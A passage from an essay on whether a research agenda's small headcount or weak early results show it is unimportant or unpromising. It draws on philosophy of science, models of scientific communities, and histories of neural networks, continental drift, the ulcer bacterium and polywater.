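The result reverses when a is greater than 1, because expected importance then grows faster than headcount. It can also reverse at a lower a if returns diminish more slowly. For example, suppose the progress that one more person adds is proportional to headcount to the power −0.3. One more person then adds four times as much progress to the smaller agenda, but that agenda has only a tenth of the expected importance, so the larger one is the better choice.

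Nobody knows the right value of the exponent a for research agendas in general. US figures on disease funding in 2006 imply a value of roughly 0.7 for the burden of disease. At that value, a disease with a hundredth of another's funding would have about 4% of the other's expected burden. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar of funding for the less-funded disease would then be worth about four times as much.

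Someone who has studied an agenda's importance directly may learn nothing more about it from the headcount. For that person, a is close to 0 and neglectedness counts in full. An outsider who knows only the headcount should apply the discount. For both people, a high marginal value doesn't show that the agenda is more important than a larger one. In the square-root example, the smaller agenda is the better choice for a newcomer even though its expected importance is only a tenth of the larger agenda's.

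80,000 Hours warns that people can make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. For example, splitting hidden corrosion into ten smaller topics would make each look more neglected, but each would be only part of the original problem.

### When one more researcher adds little

Diminishing returns may not hold for very small agendas. A new agenda may need equipment, training and a shared vocabulary before anyone gets results. "A cause can be too neglected", a 2020 post by Saulius Šimčikas, argues that the need for this groundwork can make the most neglected causes worse choices than slightly less neglected ones, according to the EA Forum's summary.

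Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. Returns rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. Suppose 20 chemists are enough to realise a method's full potential. By Kitcher's formula, the first chemist adds 0.7% of that potential and the tenth adds 7.5%. The tenth therefore adds about ten times as much as the first, although by neglectedness reasoning the first should add more.

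A research agenda can go unpursued even if the community would benefit from having some people work on it. Suppose all 100 chemists use crystallography, which has a 60% chance of success, and model-building would have a 20% chance with 20 people. Each chemist has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize. One who switched to model-building alone would have less than a 0.2% chance, but if ten switched together, each would have a 1% chance. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads may help solve this problem because they can move their whole staff at once. A funder who can pay for a team might therefore find a neglected agenda attractive even when a lone student should avoid it.

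The Global Priorities Project described a related exception to logarithmic returns. A problem may include a large, predictable amount of routine work as well as a part of unknown difficulty. If the routine work takes 1,000 units of effort, nobody can solve the problem with 900, so early effort can't succeed unless others continue it.

*Against neglectedness* goes further and rejects diminishing returns for what it calls clustered value problems, such as eradicating an infectious disease or inventing a vaccine, where nearly all the benefit comes at the end. If a breakthrough needs a fixed amount of work, someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour contributes equally to the result.

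This objection is convincing when people know roughly how much work remains, but weaker when they don't. A fusion reactor is also worth little until it works, but Cotton-Barratt's argument still applies to it, because each further year of work without success suggests that the problem is harder than people hoped. Hidden corrosion may be an intermediate case. A method that works on standing bridges might need one clever idea or decades of testing, but even a rough estimate of how common the corrosion is could be useful before the method is ready.

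### A weak substitute for looking

Even where returns diminish, the rate is rarely known. *Against neglectedness* gives several reasons why they might diminish slowly. A large problem has more easy parts, which take longer to use up, and earlier research may make later research more productive. Much of the existing effort may also miss the most important work. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, the essay counts only four that seemed to focus on factory farming. A newcomer could therefore find valuable work in a field that looks crowded.

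The essay also criticizes 80,000 Hours for treating the roughly $8 billion a year that the US government spent on climate change as a reason not to work on it. It argues that an entrepreneur would hardly avoid a market because investors had just put money into it. One commenter suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. Quadrupling the funding would then double the effective resources that another person adds. But it would also double the total, and if returns are logarithmic, that halves the value of each further unit, so the value of adding another person stays the same.

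A more basic limitation of the framework is that multiplying its three factors cancels the percentages and leaves only the good done per extra person, which is what the user wanted to know. Splitting that quantity up helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The calculation also fails for an agenda with no researchers, because the first person is an infinite percentage increase.

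*Against neglectedness* argues that neglectedness is much weaker evidence about where to work than even a shallow investigation. A small share is similarly weak evidence about importance, as the hidden-corrosion case illustrates. Suppose that either at least one in five old bridges that passed inspection has deep corrosion or almost none do, and that the agenda is important only in the first case. An engineer cuts into five randomly chosen bridges and finds sound concrete. If corrosion were that common, the chance of this result would be at most 0.8^5, or 33%, so the likelihood ratio against the agenda's importance is at least 3. That is about as strong as the evidence from a small share in the American disease figures. If she cuts into twenty and they are all sound, the ratio is at least 87, and a 10% chance that the agenda is important falls to about 0.1%. If several of the twenty are corroded,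 she has a strong reason to think the agenda is important, however few people work on it.

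## Whether weak results so far show that an agenda lacks promise

The second version of the argument from small share starts from poor results. For example, the hidden-corrosion researchers have not produced a working method in ten years, and an outsider may conclude that their questions matter little.

Poor results are more direct evidence about an agenda's promise, meaning the chance that further work on it will succeed. Promise is separate from importance, because a very hard problem can still matter a lot.

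Philosophers of science discuss promise as "pursuit-worthiness", or whether an idea deserves further work. They distinguish this from whether the idea deserves belief.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, explains why science needs this distinction. A new theory has usually passed fewer tests than its established rivals, so scientists who worked only on the best-supported theory would never develop a new one. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) similarly argues that if scientists chose which models to pursue by their current success, they would never choose half-developed ones.

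Laudan proposed that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the largest number of significant problems, but can rationally pursue whichever theory is solving new problems at the fastest rate. His example was John Dalton's atomic theory. Chemists had spent a century developing a rival theory, which explained reactions by the different tendencies of elements to combine. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios. This gave chemists a new programme of measuring atomic weights, and so a good reason to work on the theory before they had good reason to believe it.

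Laudan's test doesn't help with a new agenda, which has no record yet. The result also depends on the period chosen. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, and Fischer notes that their progress looks slow over the past decade but impressive over the past century. Their progress over either period doesn't settle what they would find with a more powerful collider.

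Slow progress can also simply mean that few people are working on an agenda. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists worked on it intensively from 1915 until the late 1920s, then mostly neglected it until the mid to late 1950s. If a theory had to progress quickly to be worth pursuing, general relativity would not have been worth pursuing during those decades of neglect.

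Suppose the twenty hidden-corrosion researchers solve 5 problems in ten years, while the other 1,980 bridge researchers solve 396. By Laudan's measure, the rest of the field progresses 79 times as fast. But the small agenda has solved one problem for every 40 years of a researcher's work, compared with one for every 50 in the rest of the field. Dividing by effort is fairer, although it makes young agendas look somewhat better than they are, because researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first.

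### How long a young programme may lag behind

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. In his account, a programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its predicted orbit, for instance, Newtonians look for another body whose gravity might be pulling on it.

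In Imre Lakatos's account, a research programme is progressive if changes to its theories lead to predictions of surprising new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its members make no such predictions, or if the predictions keep failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two of his examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict the return of a comet. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, but it happened in Russia, and they explained the failure afterwards.

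In Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Lakatos called it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to hold an early version of a research programme to strict tests, because scientists may need decades of theoretical work to reach their first new facts. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind a rival theory for decades before overtaking it in 1905 by explaining the random movement of tiny particles in a fluid. Lakatos therefore wanted to shelter a young programme from a powerful rival for a while, provided that the programme would count as progressive without the rival.

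Paul Feyerabend objected in the same volume that this standard has no practical force without a time limit. He asked, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance, so a time limit would condemn some programmes that were about to recover, which is the mistake Lakatos wanted to avoid.

Lakatos replied that his standard was for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists or funders what to do about them. Scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record. He wrote that a rival far behind may still come back, but that everyone must keep a public record of the scores. Feyerabend thought that a standard that never guides anyone's choices is hardly different from no standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer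 to this objection in Lakatos's surviving letters and considers the problem still open.

Even as an appraisal, a judgment that a research programme is degenerating can be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, applied Lakatos's standard to research on why average IQ scores differ between groups. He judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with the hereditary one. In 1987 James Flynn showed that people scored much higher than their parents or grandparents had. Heredity could not explain these gains, and the environmental programme took the lead.

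Thinking in probabilities resolves part of Feyerabend's dilemma. There is no particular year when persisting with an agenda becomes stubborn rather than patient, but evidence against it can still build up, because each further stretch of unsuccessful work makes later success somewhat less likely. How much less likely depends on how much work people did in that time.

### Judging promise without a long record

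Even when success is unlikely, an agenda may be worth pursuing if it is cheap. Duerr and Fischer compare pursuit to an investment, and Fischer writes the comparison as

pursuit-worthiness = expected gain in knowledge − cost

Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year. Five people working for ten years would cost $10 million. If they have a 5% chance of a result worth $1 billion, the expected gain is $50 million, so the work is a good investment. Employing 5,000 people for ten years would cost $10 billion, more than the result would be worth even if success were certain. Fischer warns that such calculations are rarely possible, because people can't easily put a price on knowledge or list all the outcomes of basic research.

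Philosophers have also looked for signs of promise that appear before results do. Laurie Anne Whitt proposed in 1992 that a good analogy is one such sign. When Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the Solar System, physicists already understood how planets move, so the comparison suggested which properties of the atom to investigate next. Another sign is a powerful new instrument or procedure. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer compare a young theory to a painter's sketch, which can't yet compete with finished paintings but may already show that it could become as good. Duerr and Fischer consider how likely a theory is to explain more or connect separate phenomena, and treat simplicity and familiarity as signs that it will be easier to develop.

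Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can judge promise far ahead. He reviewed studies comparing reviewers' scores for papers and proposals with the work's later success. Reviewers had some ability to predict success within about five years, but not beyond. Shaw concludes that scientists can treat all proposals as equally promising when the research has no urgent practical deadline. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too, because a field that goes too long without results or new experiments may lose the people who could continue it.

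If Shaw is even partly right, five years of poor results from a basic research agenda are weak evidence about what it might achieve in thirty.

### How an unlucky start can end good work

Scientists can share all their evidence, reason correctly and still abandon the better of two methods. This differs from an informational cascade, in which people see each other's choices but not each other's evidence.

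Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this problem with a model that two economists had proposed. In it, scientists know how often an old method works, but not whether a new method is slightly better or slightly worse. They start with different opinions about the new method and then repeat three steps:

1. Each scientist uses the method that currently seems better.
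2. Each sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Each uses Bayes' rule to update their opinion of the new method.

Scientists learn about the new method only while someone is using it. If early failures persuade all of them to go back to the old one, they will never learn whether those failures were bad luck.

A simpler example allows an exact calculation. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time, and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. A team starts out 69% sure that the new method is better, which is odds of 2.25 to 1, and keeps using it until those odds fall below even. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The team therefore gives up once its failures outnumber its successes by three. If the new method really is better, the chance that this ever happens is

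(40% ÷ 60%)³ = 8/27, or about 30%

When the team gives up, it still thinks there is a 40% chance that the new method is better. If nobody else tries the method over the next twenty years, that figure should stay at 40%. The lack of successes in that time is no further evidence against the method, though an outsider who arrives later may find it striking.

Now suppose two teams start out this way. If they take turns and share every result, they always have the same opinion, so the chance that both abandon the better method is still 30%. If they work without contact, both have to be unlucky, and the chance falls to 9%. A luckier team can later show its results to the other. The disadvantage is delay, since there is a 42% chance that exactly one team abandons the better method and uses the worse one until the two compare results.

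Zollman found a similar trade-off in computer simulations. Communities were more reliable when each scientist saw the results of only a few colleagues, but they took longer to reach the right conclusion. In a 2010 paper, he found that stubbornness can help in the same way, because scientists with strong initial opinions keep testing a method after a run of unlucky results. Combining stubbornness with limited communication is likely to do harm, since some scientists may then stay with the worse method for far too long.

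Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman's original results did not hold when they changed the methods' relative success rates or the community's size. Limiting communication helps mainly when learning is hard because the methods are nearly equal, the community is small or each scientist collects little data. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore consider limiting communication bad general advice. In a 2025 survey of such models, Zollman describes the relationship between networks and beliefs as "quite complex".

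The result of the two-team example also depends on the number of trials. If each team runs 100 trials before deciding whether to continue, it gives up the better method only about 1% of the time. Both teams then give it up about 0.1% of the time if they pool their results and about 0.01% of the time if they don't, so communication hardly matters.

The danger of an unlucky start remains despite this criticism, which concerns the benefits of isolation. In the example, a single team has a 30% chance of abandoning the better method whether or not other teams learn of its results. The danger is greatest when people judge a method on few trials, and a small agenda often has the resources for only a few.

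### Five people or five thousand

The evidence from poor results has a likelihood ratio like the one for a small share:

P(poor results | no promise) ÷ P(poor results | promise, and the effort so far)

Suppose an agenda either has promise and will produce a usable method after enough work, or has no promise and never will. Nobody knows how much work a promising agenda would need. As in Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about problems of unknown difficulty, the chance is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100,000 years of a researcher's work, so 10 to 100 years is as likely as 100 to 1,000. The table shows what an outsider who initially gives the agenda a 50% chance of having promise should conclude after ten years without a usable method.

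| Researchers working for ten years | Chance of no method yet if the agenda has promise | Likelihood ratio against promise | Chance of promise, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 50 | 58% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 500 | 33% | 3.1 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 13 | 7% |

Ten years of failure is strong evidence against an agenda if five thousand people worked on it, but very little evidence if only five did. The hidden-corrosion agenda has had twenty researchers for ten years, which gives a ratio of about 1.5.

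But effort is only a rough guide. Five thousand people who all try the same method may learn little more than fifty would. Some work also takes time no matter how many people do it. For example, extra researchers can't make the steel in a standing bridge corrode faster.

How much weak results count against an agenda also depends on how soon a promising one should produce results. If a drug should lower blood pressure within a month, a careful trial that finds no effect after three months is strong evidence against it. But a promising programme that needs decades of theory before its first test could easily have no results after ten years. The supporters' own forecasts help in judging how long to wait. If the corrosion researchers expected a working detector within five years, its absence after ten should count for more than if they had expected to need thirty.

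Sometimes an agenda lacks something that its own researchers cannot supply. Feyerabend pointed out that testing Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves required knowledge of the atmosphere, of moving bodies and of how people see through telescopes. There was no reason to expect these subjects to keep pace with astronomy, so evidence against a new theory might show only that other sciences had not caught up. Neural network research before 2012 similarly depended on computing power and data from elsewhere. If an agenda cannot succeed without what it lacks, poor results are no evidence against its promise, even after 5,000 people have worked on it for ten years.

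An agenda may produce poor results because it lacks something it needs, and still not be worth pursuing. Physicists expect their best theory of matter to fail at the tiny distances where gravity becomes important for particles. Fischer reports that testing it there with current technology would take a collider about 10 million kilometres in size. That collider isn't worth funding, even though the lack of such tests is no evidence against any theory of what happens at those distances.

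Supporters can also blame a missing ingredient after every failure, much as Lakatos complained that Marxists explained away their failed predictions. The excuse is more credible if they name the ingredient in advance and say what they expect to achieve with it. If the corrosion researchers say they need a stronger X-ray source to see deep into concrete, and they get one, another ten years without a working method would count against them much more than the first ten did.

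## Small research programmes that became central, and others that failed

Neural networks, continental drift and the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers all had few supporters for decades before they became central to their fields. Polywater and cold fusion each attracted a rush of researchers and then lost nearly all of them. These cases show why each agenda's share was small and how much of the reason people could have worked out at the time. They can't show how often a small agenda turns out to matter, because people are more likely to forget the neglected ideas that failed than the ones that succeeded.

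### Neural networks and a proof about one layer

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early kind, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines cannot do some apparently easy tasks. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the machine must answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t, the machine has to meet four conditions:

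- neither input on, answer no: 0 ≤ t
- only input 1 on, answer yes: w₁ > t
- only input 2 on, answer yes: w₂ > t
- both inputs on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The two "yes" conditions together give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the condition for both inputs, so no choice of weights can work.

This proof doesn't apply to a network with an extra layer of units in the middle. One middle unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output unit turns on when only the first of these is active. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers were possible, but nobody had a good way to train them, and they suspected that this extension would be sterile too. That judgement about the prospects of multilayer networks had much less support than the theorem.

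In the usual history, the book showed that researchers had to abandon neural networks. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this reading grew out of the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that was establishing its own institutions and its claim on resources. Symbolic AI, which gave programs explicit facts and rules to reason with, was the mainstream approach from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

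Interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s, when researchers learned to train networks of several layers with backpropagation, a method that works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. But on many other tasks, rival methods did as well or better with less computing, and most of the field preferred them. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to fund a small programme, led by Geoffrey Hinton, that brought together a few researchers who had kept working on neural networks, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

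The results of a 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, persuaded the rest of the field. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories and were marked wrong if the correct label was not among their five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network that was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best team and 25.8% for the previous year's winner. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was below 4%, and nearly every leading AI system is now a neural network.

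### The hardware lottery

Most of the ideas behind the 2012 network were over twenty years old. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. She dates its combination with the kind of network that later won at ImageNet to 1989. She attributes much of the delay to computer chips. An idea wins what she calls the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

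Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor can carry out almost any set of instructions, but it works through them mostly in sequence and fetches data through a single narrow channel to its memory. Large networks quickly used up that channel's capacity. Graphics chips, which engineers had developed for video games and animation, can do many simple multiplications at once, and researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s. According to Hooker, a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a project a year later did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

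Software also made neural network research harder. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages designed for logical expressions. Building neural networks in them was cumbersome, and good software for networks became common only in the 2000s.

Hooker calls this pattern the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark about happy and unhappy families. Success requires several things to go right, so the lack of any one is enough for failure. Suppose a sound idea needs four outside ingredients, each independently available with a probability of 70%. All four will be available only 24% of the time, so the idea will fail 76% of the time. If an unsound idea always fails, then failure is only about 1.3 times as likely for an unsound idea as for a sound one, which makes it weak evidence against soundness.

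Hardware is only part of the explanation. The 2012 network also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected before ImageNet. Researchers invented backpropagation more than once, which suggests that news of it spread slowly. Faster chips would not have helped people who had never heard of it. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

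Someone looking at the field in 1995 could still have seen that the small number of researchers was poor evidence against neural networks, but could hardly have known that the networks would win. The 1969 proof applied to networks with one layer, and networks with more layers already worked on handwriting. Supporters had also argued, in essays published in the early 1980s, that neural networks lacked the massively parallel hardware they would need. But several attempts at special machines had failed commercially, and an observer could not have known how much computing would be enough.

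The lottery may now favour particular kinds of neural network. Hooker reports that capsule networks, designed to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most laboratories use. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so a small group can't make one just to test its idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. Chipmakers optimise for transformers, and this may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a program repeatedly refines a whole passage.

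### Expert systems and the opposite mistake

Expert systems had a large share of AI researchers when neural networks had a small one. An expert system applies "if-then" rules that its builders have collected from human specialists. Stanford's MYCIN, for example, recommended antibiotics for infections. Digital Equipment Corporation saved millions of dollars a year by using XCON to work out which parts belonged in each customer's computer order. In the 1980s other companies rushed to build their own expert systems, start-ups sold computers designed to run LISP, and Japan's government launched a ten-year Fifth Generation project based on logic programming.

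Headcount in 1985 would have suggested that expert systems were far more promising than neural networks. Within a few years the market for LISP machines collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without transforming the industry as its planners had hoped. Companies found that specialists struggled to put their knowledge into rules, and that systems with thousands of rules were expensive to maintain. Some useful systems survived, but the agenda's share of AI research shrank.

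Warning signs were public by 1984, when John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, described how MYCIN would treat a patient with cholera. It would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, although the patient would die of the disease long before the course ended. MYCIN had rules about drugs and bacteria but no general knowledge of what happens to sick people. No one needed to count researchers to ask whether adding more rules would fix this.

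Hooker thinks it is hard to separate the long popularity of symbolic methods from how well they suited the programming languages and machines of the time. If so, the same tools inflated the share of symbolic methods and depressed that of neural networks. Suppose that 10% of the agendas that suit the available tools are promising, and that 60% of the promising ones and 40% of the others grow large. A large share then raises the chance that such an agenda is promising from 10% to only 14%. People who discount a small share because the agenda lacked tools should also discount a large share that depends on convenient tools.

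### Continental drift on two sides of the Atlantic

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. This would explain why their coastlines fit together, why similar fossils and rocks are found on opposite sides of oceans, and why some places show traces of very different past climates. Geologists already had reason to want a new theory. The old one, in which the Earth's crust wrinkled as the planet cooled and shrank, could not account for the amount of folding in the Alps, and physicists had discovered that radioactive rocks produce heat, which undermined the assumption of steady cooling.

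According to the physicist James Trefil, geologists in Germany widely debated Wegener's book on continental drift. The two main objections he names are that no one could think of a force capable of moving continents and that critics doubted the data supported Wegener. The objection about force was serious. Wegener had suggested forces connected with the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that they were far too weak.

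The historian Naomi Oreskes says in *Continental Drift* that geologists did not reject the theory for lack of a mechanism. Several scientists offered one. John Joly suggested that radioactive heat periodically melts the layer beneath the continents, which lets small forces move them. Arthur Holmes proposed that the same heat drives slow currents in the solid but plastic rock of the mantle, and that these currents carry the continents. Geologists widely read and cited Holmes, and his explanation is close to the modern one. They also had evidence that the rock below could flow, because Scandinavia was still rising after losing the ice that had weighed it down.

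American geologists were much more hostile to drift than European ones. The weakness of Wegener's forces can't explain the difference, since it was the same on both continents. Oreskes gives three reasons that do vary by country:

- Americans believed that good scientists weigh several hypotheses against observations, and they thought Wegener had started with his theory and then looked for support.
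- American surveyors had predicted the effects of gravity across the United States very precisely by assuming that mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. Drift would make the crust thicker in some places than in others, which contradicted that assumption.
- Geologists used present conditions to interpret the past. If continents moved, then fossils of tropical animals might no longer be a reliable guide to where the tropics had been.

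NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds a simpler reason. Some of the best evidence for drift was in the Southern Hemisphere, where few North American geologists worked, so the theory addressed problems they weren't working on. Many historians see a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists as the turning point in American opinion, but *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this and notes that Americans had discussed drift extensively before then.

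Reginald Daly of Harvard, the strongest American defender of continental drift, urged his colleagues to take up the theory, but few did. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the matching fossils by proposing that narrow strips of land had once joined the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these land bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain, yet many American geologists accepted them. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough case for drift in 1937, but it had little effect in North America.

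The evidence that changed their minds came from magnetism. In the 1950s British geophysicists found that old rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea and proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in mid-ocean and spreads outwards. Lawrence Morley, and independently Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, worked out how to test this:

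1. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools.
2. The field reverses from time to time.
3. If the sea floor spreads, it should therefore carry parallel stripes of rock magnetised in opposite directions.

For example, if the sea floor moves away from the ridge at 3 centimetres a year and the magnetic field keeps one direction for 500,000 years, the stripe on each side should be 15 kilometres wide. Much of the magnetic data already existed because the US Navy had been paying for sea-floor surveys since the Second World War for military reasons. Scientists had confirmed the stripes by 1966, and by the early 1970s plate tectonics, the theory that combines drifting continents with a spreading sea floor, had unified the earth sciences.

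In the 1930s nobody could have known that continental drift was right, but a careful outsider could have noticed that its share of researchers varied by country. European and American geologists could read the same papers, so local training or local rocks must explain part of any difference in opinion between them, and a count of American geologists is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The outsider could also have compared the sunken land bridges with Holmes's convection currents and asked which had any support beyond the facts it was meant to explain.

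### How quickly doctors accepted that bacteria cause ulcers

*Publish or perish* gives the popular version of the ulcer story, in which two Australians found the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, "Nobody believed them", and one had to swallow it to persuade the scientific community. Much of this is true, but it exaggerates how long the resistance lasted and how complete it was.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, saw spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's inflamed stomach. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, began working with him in 1981. Two people worked on this new agenda, while most specialists studied stomach acid.

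Pathologists had seen bacteria in the stomach since the 1870s but treated them as contaminants or as a consequence of disease. Warren (2018) recalls in his Nobel lecture that when he was a student, the absence of bacterial growth in the stomach was a "known fact", too obvious to need much mention. He explains that routine work rarely challenged this belief because surgical samples were poorly preserved. When surgeons removed part of a stomach, preservative soaked in slowly from the outside, and by the time it reached the lining, the tissue had begun to digest itself and any bacteria had disappeared. Autopsy samples were even worse.

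Researchers rarely discussed bacteria as a cause of peptic ulcers even before the 1954 study that historians and philosophers long blamed for the idea's neglect. In that study, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Zollman used the episode to illustrate his model of scientists who share a misleading result and all abandon the better theory. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four (2.5%) mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 of the 162 mentioned acid.

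A wider search of the medical database PubMed gave a similar result. Between 1943 and 1953, ten of 2,579 papers on peptic ulcers also used a word beginning with "bacter", and most of the ten were about something else. Between 1954 and 1964, the figure was 13 of 3,251. The share was 0.4% in both periods, so these figures show no sign of a collapse after Palmer. The search covers only English-language work, and Radomski and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when interest faded.

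Critics of the theory that bacteria cause ulcers had real evidence, but it concerned bacteria other than the one later found to cause them. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Rosenow argued that streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils travelled through the blood and caused ulcers. Other scientists could not reproduce his results, and his remedy of removing every site of infection was dangerous and impractical. Another researcher's work on a different bacterium also failed to replicate. Meanwhile, surgeons could treat ulcers quite successfully by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors came to see stress as an important cause.

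Marshall and Warren had an advantage that earlier doctors lacked. Flexible fibre-optic endoscopes, which came into clinical use in the early 1960s, let doctors take fresh samples from a living stomach (Thagard 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria II*). Warren also used a silver stain that made the bacteria much easier to see. Growing the bacteria in a laboratory was harder. About thirty attempts failed, partly because of faulty incubators, and technicians threw out each plate if nothing was visible after 48 hours. Over the Easter weekend of 1982 they left one plate for five days, and colonies appeared.

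That year the two men studied 100 patients and found the bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had an ulcer in the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach. If 60% of the patients carried it and it had nothing to do with ulcers, the chance that all 13 would carry it would be 0.6¹³, or about 1 in 770. The finding was strong evidence of a link, but it could not rule out that ulcers made it easier for the bacterium to grow.

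*Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard 1997) describes the later stages. In 1983, an Australian conference accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected Marshall's report. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published the findings in 1983 and 1984. Bacteriologists soon agreed that a new species lived in the human stomach. Gastroenterologists were slower to accept that it caused ulcers, because they already attributed ulcers to acid and had drugs that relieved the symptoms. But they also knew that ulcers usually came back after treatment, which their explanation did not account for well.

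In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He recovered before any ulcer could form, so the experiment did not show that the bacterium causes ulcers. Trials of antibiotics were more persuasive. In a trial that Marshall and his colleagues ran from 1985 to 1987, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the infection and 21% of those who had lost it. Critics replied that bismuth, one of the drugs used, might have healed the ulcers by some means other than killing the bacteria. Austrian researchers then ran a trial without bismuth, and in 1993 reported that ulcers had returned in 85% of patients who did not take antibiotics and 2% of those who did.

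The idea that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers met with ridicule at first, but other researchers tested it within a few years, and most of the field changed its mind when the results came in. In February 1994, ten years after the main *Lancet* paper, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. The trials took up several of those years. By 1997 scientists had published more than 3,000 papers on the bacterium.

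A contemporary could have seen in 1984 that the bacterial theory of ulcers deserved a trial. By 1950, two researchers had already found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the usual stains could miss them. Their study was small and inconclusive, but it showed that most researchers had never looked for the bacteria with a method that worked.

### Polywater

In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water condensing inside very thin quartz tubes seemed to turn into a different liquid, one that was thicker than ordinary water, froze at a lower temperature and boiled at a much higher one. Boris Deryagin, a prominent physical chemist in Moscow, took over the research. Western scientists became excited in 1969, when an American team reported that the liquid's infrared spectrum matched no known substance. The team proposed that water molecules had joined into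 long chains, and called the liquid polywater.

Hundreds of papers on polywater followed. It appealed to researchers because it would have changed basic chemistry and because the equipment was cheap. The tubes yielded so little of it that chemists struggled to analyse it, but when they succeeded, they found sodium, chlorine and other impurities. Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories showed that the infrared spectrum of his own sweat closely resembled that of polywater. When other teams cleaned their apparatus more carefully, the strange liquid no longer formed. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results.

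Sceptics had a good argument against polywater even before the chemical analysis. If it were more stable than ordinary water, as its supporters believed, some of the world's water should have turned into it long ago. Anyone could also have asked from the beginning whether a sample of proven purity had ever shown the effect. Chemists almost entirely stopped studying polywater because they had answered that question, so its small share of their attention today is very good evidence that it does not exist.

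### Cold fusion, tested twice

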